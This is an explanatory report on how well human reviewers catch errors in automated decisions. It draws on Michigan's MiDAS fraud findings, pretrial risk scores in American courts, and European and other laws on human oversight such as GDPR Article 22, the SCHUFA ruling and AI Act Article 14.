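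Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined its cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results for findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 that nobody had appealed. These results allow a rare comparison between decisions that software made alone and decisions in which staff took part.

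| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high when an investigator was involved, but the investigator may not have caused the difference. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. If more of the computer's cases were of that kind, its reversal rate would be higher whether or not the people concerned had lied.

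A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

The line between the groups is also unclear. In court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been automatic, but its own review attributes 64% to the computer. The count depends largely on whether a clerk who opens a case or records that no reply came has "taken part" in the decision. An employee swore that she had decided claimant Hyon Pak's case, but according to the records, an automatic process moved it from "pending" to "closed" about four hours after a member of staff opened it. Any law that protects people only from fully automated decisions, as European data-protection law largely does, has to settle what counts as taking part.

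The higher error rate of 93% that people often quote comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The later figures are better because they cover far more cases.

The 44% may be the more useful number for anyone designing human oversight, because investigators still got nearly half their cases wrong by the agency's own later standard. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a progress count for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The main source of error was spreading wages across the quarter, which the original finding had relied on in 72% of the reversals. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software, so anyone who followed the instructions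 would repeat its mistake. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and investigators could have contacted these claimants before accusing them.

### What the American courts decided

Officials in Michigan had also received warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud, and in November it concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

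The claimants' lawsuits had mixed results. In a 2017 settlement of the first federal case, the state agreed to have trained staff review suspected fraud and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. In a second federal case, brought by Patti Jo Cahoo and others, the judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed basic requirements of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes someone's property. But he refused to let the claimants sue as a group, because the system's faults had affected them in different ways.

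In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave two of the agency's supervisors immunity from the remaining claims. It reasoned in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the claimants in this case had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

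State courts were more helpful. The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. Three months later, Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. According to Bridge Michigan, only about 3,200 people shared it, because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015. The state had separately refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people by 2019, according to its *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

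### Why appeals did not correct the rule

If one official in a hundred misunderstands a rule, the mistake harms people in about 1% of cases, and a colleague or manager may notice that her results differ from everyone else's. A mistake in software affects every case it applies to at once, and there are no differing results to make anyone suspicious. This argument from scale holds even if the software makes fewer kinds of mistake than officials do.

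Appeals are a reasonable way to catch occasional errors, but they worked badly as a substitute for checking evidence beforehand. In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. In a later mass review, the agency reversed some 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, or nearly 44,000.

Australians complained even less. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the online system's debts in the five months to March 2017. If the department kept sending 20,000 notices a week, that was fewer than one complaint per thousand notices. A government that measured errors by counting complaints would have thought the system was working well.

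A successful appeal may also come too late or help only the person who appealed. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the Michigan case, protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later. It then accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. In Australia, Carney's rulings helped the people whose appeals he heard, but the department kept using the rule he had rejected against hundreds of thousands of others.

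The first section suggested asking what happens if the person on duty does nothing. Neither of these systems required anyone on duty, so the question applies instead to the person accused. If that person did not respond, the Australian system raised a debt and the Michigan system made a finding of fraud. A more cautious design would have a member of staff make further enquiries when someone does not respond.

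### The case for automating benefits

Human officials can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced. Two people with the same earnings may get different decisions because one met a more generous officer. Software that applies a correct rule would treat them alike. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped expose MiDAS, acknowledged in an interview with Michigan Public (2015) that computers are more efficient and consistent than human adjudicators and cost less. Software also leaves records that make mass correction possible. Once Michigan accepted that its rule was wrong, it could identify everyone MiDAS had accused, which would be much harder after years of scattered misjudgements by individual officers.

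Speed matters to claimants too. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had closed 72.7% of them by December 2022, partly by using rules in MiDAS. About 800,000 were still open, and in nearly 80% of those the agency had not paid the claim. If a person had to examine every file, innocent people could wait months for money they needed for rent.

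The two scandals do not refute this defence, because both governments used a bad rule, and an officer with a calculator would have got the same wrong answers from it. Robodebt began a year before the online system, with staff raising averaged debts by hand. Replacing the software with officials who had to follow the same instructions would have slowed the harm but not made the debts accurate.

The cases do count against letting software turn a suspicion into a debt or a penalty. The federal judge in Michigan saw nothing inherently wrong with spreading wages evenly to find cases worth investigating, but thought it unfair to find someone guilty of fraud on that basis alone. If the agency had used averaging only to flag cases, it would have wasted some of an investigator's time, but it treated the result as proof and took people's wages.

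The argument about speed is also weaker for old debts than for new claims. Every week of delay hurts a claimant waiting for her first payment, so there is a good case for letting software approve it. When the state is recovering money it paid out three years ago, taking another month to ask an employer for weekly wage records does the state little harm. California's rule for health insurers, which lets software approve treatment but not refuse it, would suit benefits for a similar reason.

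## Risk scores in American courts: whether judges correct an algorithm

Robodebt and MiDAS often issued accusations without an official looking at the case. In many American courts, software scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, but a judge makes the decision after a hearing at which both sides can speak, and may ignore the score. These are good conditions for catching an algorithm's mistakes, so the courts are a useful test of whether people catch them.

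### From nine facts to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. A pretrial risk score is meant to inform that decision. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), relies on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It does not consider race, gender, or whether the defendant has a job or a home.

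Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact. Suppose police arrest Daniel, an invented 21-year-old, for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour (a less serious crime), for which he paid a fine. He also missed a court date last year. A dash means the fact does not count towards that score.

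| Fact about Daniel | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony (serious crime) conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
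| Missed none before that | 0 | – | – |
| Never sentenced to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Final score** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Each court system then decides what the scores should lead to. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that Dane County, Wisconsin, used. If the first two scores were both below 5, the county recommended a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. Otherwise it recommended cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. A violence flag or certain serious charges also led the county to recommend cash bail.

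Daniel's risk score of 5 for a new arrest leads to a recommendation of cash bail. If he were 23, he would have five points instead of seven, which would lower his score to 4 and change the recommendation to release. People chose the points and the cut-off, and the software only does the addition.

The judge can still release Daniel, for example if his lawyer shows that he missed court while he was in hospital. She can also check the score's inputs, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print all nine results on every report. She might notice that the missed court date belonged to another man with the same name.

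### When an override helps

A reviewer can fail by following a wrong recommendation or by overruling a right one. The second mistake can do more damage, because a reasonably good tool is right much more often than it is wrong. People who argue for human oversight usually have the first mistake in mind.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 right and 200 wrong, and the judge can choose only between release and cash bail.

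| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 800 |
| Overrules 30% of cases at random | 60 | 240 | 620 |
| Catches half the errors but is often suspicious without cause | 100 | 160 | 740 |
| Catches half the errors and is rarely suspicious without cause | 100 | 40 | 860 |

Although the last two reviewers catch the same number of errors, one worsens the results and the other improves them. With this tool, a reviewer improves the results only if she is more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, she would have to be more than nine times as likely. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, even if she stays alert.

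The table gives both kinds of wrong decision equal weight, but in court they harm different people. Unnecessary cash bail can keep a harmless person in jail, while a mistaken release can lead to a new victim. Judges also have more to fear from a mistaken release, because a crime by someone they released may reach the newspapers, but nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

### Kentucky's judges drift back

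Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016, as The Intercept (2020) reports. Stevenson said that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

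Her results show that the score's influence did not last, but not that the judges were wrong to depart from it. The law's benefits were modest even at the start. The number of people who actually left jail rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes also rose a little.

The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges more often replaced the lenient default with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Some of the difference was geographical, because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The two results can both be true, since Albright studied the conditions judges set and Stevenson studied who stayed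 in jail. But Albright's result is a warning that the power to overrule a score can bring back a bias that the score was supposed to reduce.

Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare its experience with Kentucky's. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Stevenson and Doleac's later work, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. That may not have been a mistake, because many judges think youth makes a person less to blame, and a risk score measures only the likelihood of reoffending, which is higher for the young. A judge can therefore accept that a score is accurate and still have a good reason not to follow it.

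### Amateurs with a score

Neither state's records can easily show whether people predict better with a score than without one. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in an experiment for their 2019 paper, *Disparate Interactions*. More than 500 people recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw a risk score.

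Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, so on average their changes made the predictions worse. They could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were amateurs who could earn only a small bonus for accurate predictions, and the defendant profiles they read contained little that the software had not already used. The experiment is good evidence that common sense alone does not correct a score, but it is weaker evidence about judges.

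### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the printout to the court commissioner, the judicial officer who holds first hearings, only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's work and family.

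The interim results cover 1,891 cases before a single commissioner. The agreement figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the rest come from Imai and colleagues' counts.

| Result | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
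| Decision was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Defendant received a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendant committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the score slightly more often when the commissioner could see it, but the rate of signature bonds barely changed. The score therefore seems to have affected who had to pay bail more than how many people did. The commissioner still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them, so the review was much more than a formality.

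It is harder to establish whether those rejections were right, because nobody can observe how a defendant on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to be decided with or without the score. Because of it, the same share of each group should be people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If more of these people receive signature bonds in one group, that group must contain fewer unnecessary cash bails. By Imai and colleagues' counts, 53.1% of defendants received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the commissioner saw the score, against 52.4% when he did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

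In the final version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) conclude that showing the commissioner the score did not significantly improve his accuracy, and that he did not necessarily overrule it in the right cases. A sample of this size could still miss an improvement of a few percentage points.

But the analysis found that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The commissioner's decisions came out better than the score's if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, was also harsher than the commissioner when the researchers gave it the same facts. These results support keeping the commissioner, even though the score did not help him.

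*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the full trial. Defendants who, like Daniel, scored 5 for risk of new arrest received signature bonds in 58% of cases when the judge did not have the score and 45% when the judge did. But providing the score made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

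Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect reviewer could not have improved these outcomes much by choosing between bail and a signature bond. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the PSA did little good in Dane County, but only limited evidence about whether judges can correct a better score.

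### The screeners who noticed

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at spotting wrong scores. They screen hotline reports of abuse and neglect to decide which need an investigation, and software gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a software fault miscalculated some scores. As Lee and colleagues recount, the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

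These workers had information that did not depend on the score. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the fault made a family with a long history look safe, the records would contradict the score. Green and Chen's participants had nothing comparable. The Dane County commissioner had a police account and the lawyers' arguments, but could not tell from them that the PSA was a weak predictor, because a single case does not show how well a score predicts.

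Independent evidence is not always enough for people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, since wrong AI advice misled experienced radiologists who had the mammogram in front of them. The errors in the screeners' scores may have been easier to see. A mistake in the inputs conflicts with a record that someone can check, whereas a slightly suspicious shadow on a scan is ambiguous enough for the software's advice to sway a radiologist. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured whether workers rejected miscalculated scores, not whether children were safer as a result.

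In another study of the same hotline, Lee and colleagues report the opposite of Albright's result, with workers' discretion reducing a racial disparity. Following the software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether experts follow a score merely because it is there. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officer saw. For more than 70% of applicants, the two models' scores fell in different tenths of the ranking. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Officers who read essays and recommendation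 letters can evidently form their own view. But the experiment cannot show whether they were right to ignore the score, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

### What Loomis requires

The Wisconsin Supreme Court set rules for judges who use risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were secret. *Pretrial Assessments*, by the pretrial agencies' association NAPSA, quotes researchers who say the tool's owner refuses to share which factors it uses or how it weights them.

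The court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could at least check the answers and records that went into his score. But it set three conditions for future cases:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely be supervised in the community.
- The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
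- The report containing the score must carry a written warning. It says that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that it may overrate the risk from minority offenders, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

*Loomis* concerns sentencing, and none of these studies tested its warning, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. The warning gives judges good reasons to doubt COMPAS in general, but does not help them identify which defendants it has scored wrongly. A judge who responds by trusting every score less will overrule correct scores as well as wrong ones, like the random reviewer in the table. The Allegheny workers did not need a warning because they had facts to compare with the score.

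Requiring judges to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can examine them. But a judge can find reasons after the score has influenced her, so a written reason does not show what led to the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that the judges invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions.

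The ban on letting the score decide is hardest to apply when the other evidence is evenly balanced. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a bail hearing in Dane County at which a prosecutor's intern asked for $300 in cash and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". In a case like this, the score decides the outcome, even if the judge regards it as only one factor. *Loomis* does not govern bail, however, and using a score this way is sensible if it predicts well.

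Courts could do more by checking overrides. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend that the county clarify its override procedures and monitor how they affect decisions. A court that records each departure and the reason for it can check, as Albright did, whether judges depart more harshly for one race. To find out whether the departures are right, a court would usually need an experiment like Dane County's, because it cannot tell from outcomes alone what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

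## European law on human oversight: the SCHUFA ruling and the AI Act

The commissioner in Dane County could hear from lawyers and was free to ignore the risk score. When software assesses people for a loan or a job, most get no such hearing. Two European Union laws try to give them some protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to design risky systems so that people can oversee them. Both laws assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong.

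### The right in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's highest court treats this right as a ban, which companies must obey even if nobody complains.

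The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

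The word "solely" leaves a gap in Article 22. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a day with no human involvement, so it falls under the article. The lender could then pay one employee to click "confirm" on each refusal and argue that a person now decides and Article 22 no longer applies, even though she would have about 29 seconds for each one in an eight-hour day.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that European regulators' guidelines require human involvement in a decision to be more than symbolic. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

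### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's reviewers met that standard. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their income from the app. Its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that under its protocols they had to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

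The court found that three of the four dismissals were solely automated, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver had an interview before losing his account, which the court accepted as a sign of real human involvement.

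Uber's risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown its checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) describes how a lower court had accepted the two-person check as meaningful in 2021. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done, which seems the better approach because only the company has the records. But an interview is an imperfect test, since a reviewer can listen to the driver without being free to reach a different answer.

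The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and by October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when Uber was fined €825 million (OECD, *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process*, 2026). Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. Uber also faces a collective claim that its software breaches Article 22 when it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*).

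In its 2023 ruling, however, the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that this leaves out people whose cases a human formally decides but an algorithm largely determines. He hopes the broader view, which Austria's regulator took in 2020, will prevail.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Eight months later the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. To predict whether someone will repay a loan, SCHUFA compares them with people who have similar characteristics. It sells the resulting scores to banks and other businesses.

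A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions about loans.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

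1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. It must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The CJEU therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA could continue only if one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one. The German court seriously doubted that it did.

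The ruling weakens the defence that an employee confirmed each decision. If an outside company supplies the lender's scores, a court can look at how often a low score leads to a refusal, which the lender's records should show. It doesn't have to establish how carefully the employee considered each case.

But a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is token. If the score is accurate, a careful loan officer would also agree with it most of the time. The CJEU also set no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling relied on a finding that a low score almost always led to refusal, so it is unclear whether it would apply if banks refused only 70% of low scorers. A judge who rejects a quarter of a tool's recommendations, as the Dane County commissioner did, might not draw on it "strongly" enough for the ruling to apply.

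The ruling may matter beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection commissioner considered it relevant to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An employer whose software ranks job applicants could then face the same question about how closely its managers follow the ranking.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. It does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the customer to carry out.

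The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do. The examples here imagine software that ranks job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices when it starts rejecting everyone from one university |
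| Remain aware of automation bias | She reads some applications before looking at their ranks |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | She interviews someone whom the software ranked near the bottom |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts it before it sends out wrong rejections |

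The second requirement is probably the weakest. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Hiding the rank until the overseer has read the application, as ScreenTrustCAD did with its mammogram scores, should work better.

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

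Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 1%. But a face-matching system picks out people who look alike, so the reviewers will often make the same mistakes. The share that both confirm would therefore be between 1% and 10%, and it would rise if the second reviewer knew the first reviewer's decision.

EU or national lawmakers can also drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match there can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

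### Two more years to wait

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk fields, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, people in Europe must rely mainly on Article 22.

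The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and consulted on them until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer, a high-risk system remains high-risk under the draft if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output. This should stop companies from using a token reviewer to escape the AI Act, as they might to get around Article 22. Spain's AI agency has published its own guide to the oversight requirements (AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*).

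The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also been working on a technical standard that covers human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts the standard, a company that follows it can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The standard will matter a great deal because Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how long she should have for each case.

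### Britain and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act puts into legislation a test that the EU leaves to guidelines and court rulings, and that the Kraków reviewers would probably have failed.

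The British Act is more lenient about solely automated decisions. It allows most of them and keeps tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. Britain has therefore made it harder to pass off a token reviewer as a decision-maker, but companies have less reason to try because most automated decisions are allowed. The Act also relies more heavily on people to challenge bad decisions, although few of those who received Robodebt notices complained.

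Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, classifies federal departments' systems by how much harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Likely effects on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Software |
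| 2 | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| 3 | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| 4 | Over 75% | Permanent | A person |

The directive also covers tools that only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a person who merely confirms the software's output. The directive lets software handle minor decisions quickly and leaves staff more time for serious ones. But departments score their own systems, and a system just below the line between levels 2 and 3 does not need a human decision. Strong safeguards can reduce the score by 15%, enough to move a system from 58% to below the line.

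Canada's rule makes sense only if a human decision is safer when the stakes are high. The evidence for this is mixed.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiment in which amateurs made a risk score's predictions worse, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use flawed tools. An agency that would struggle to defend letting a biased algorithm decide alone can say that an official always makes the final decision. The official may then take the blame if something goes wrong.

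Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the agency's form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's first claim is too broad, because the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores. But it is a good reason not to assume that oversight works. His second claim is harder to test, since nobody can observe which tools governments would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer. *Loomis* fits the claim fairly well, because the Wisconsin court allowed judges to keep using a secret score partly on the condition that they did not let it determine the sentence.

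The AI Act is less open to this criticism than Article 22 because it also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management. Article 14 treats human oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain despite those standards. A supplier should not be able to use a human overseer to excuse a system that fails to meet them. Whether this works in practice will depend on how strictly regulators enforce the standards.

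### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by an AI system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers later interviewed some participants and held workshops with experts and policymakers.

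Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. Their answers also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

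The result is less surprising because the participants judged one case at a time. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each rejected woman may have a plausible weakness in her application, so no single recommendation looks wrong. An overseer who reverses 10% of the recommendations at random would, on average, choose 58 men and 42 women. She would have changed 20 of the 200 decisions but narrowed the gap only from 20 people to 16.

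The experiment is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, especially because the participants were professionals. It does not show that all oversight fails, since an auditor doing what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight would compare the two totals in the example and notice the gap immediately. The experiment also suggests that fixing the system beforehand works better than asking someone to correct its output afterwards.

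### What employers could change

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that an overseer's failure is often her employer's fault. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account that gives four requirements for effective oversight. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (for instance, she must not be exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer influences all four. Cigna's doctors could not have learned enough in 1.2 seconds to recognise a problem, and UnitedHealth's target gave staff a reason not to use the discretion they had.

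Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. But it doesn't limit their workload, and too many cases can make the other requirements ineffective. If a proper review takes ten minutes and the software produces 200 cases a day, an employer needs more than four full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

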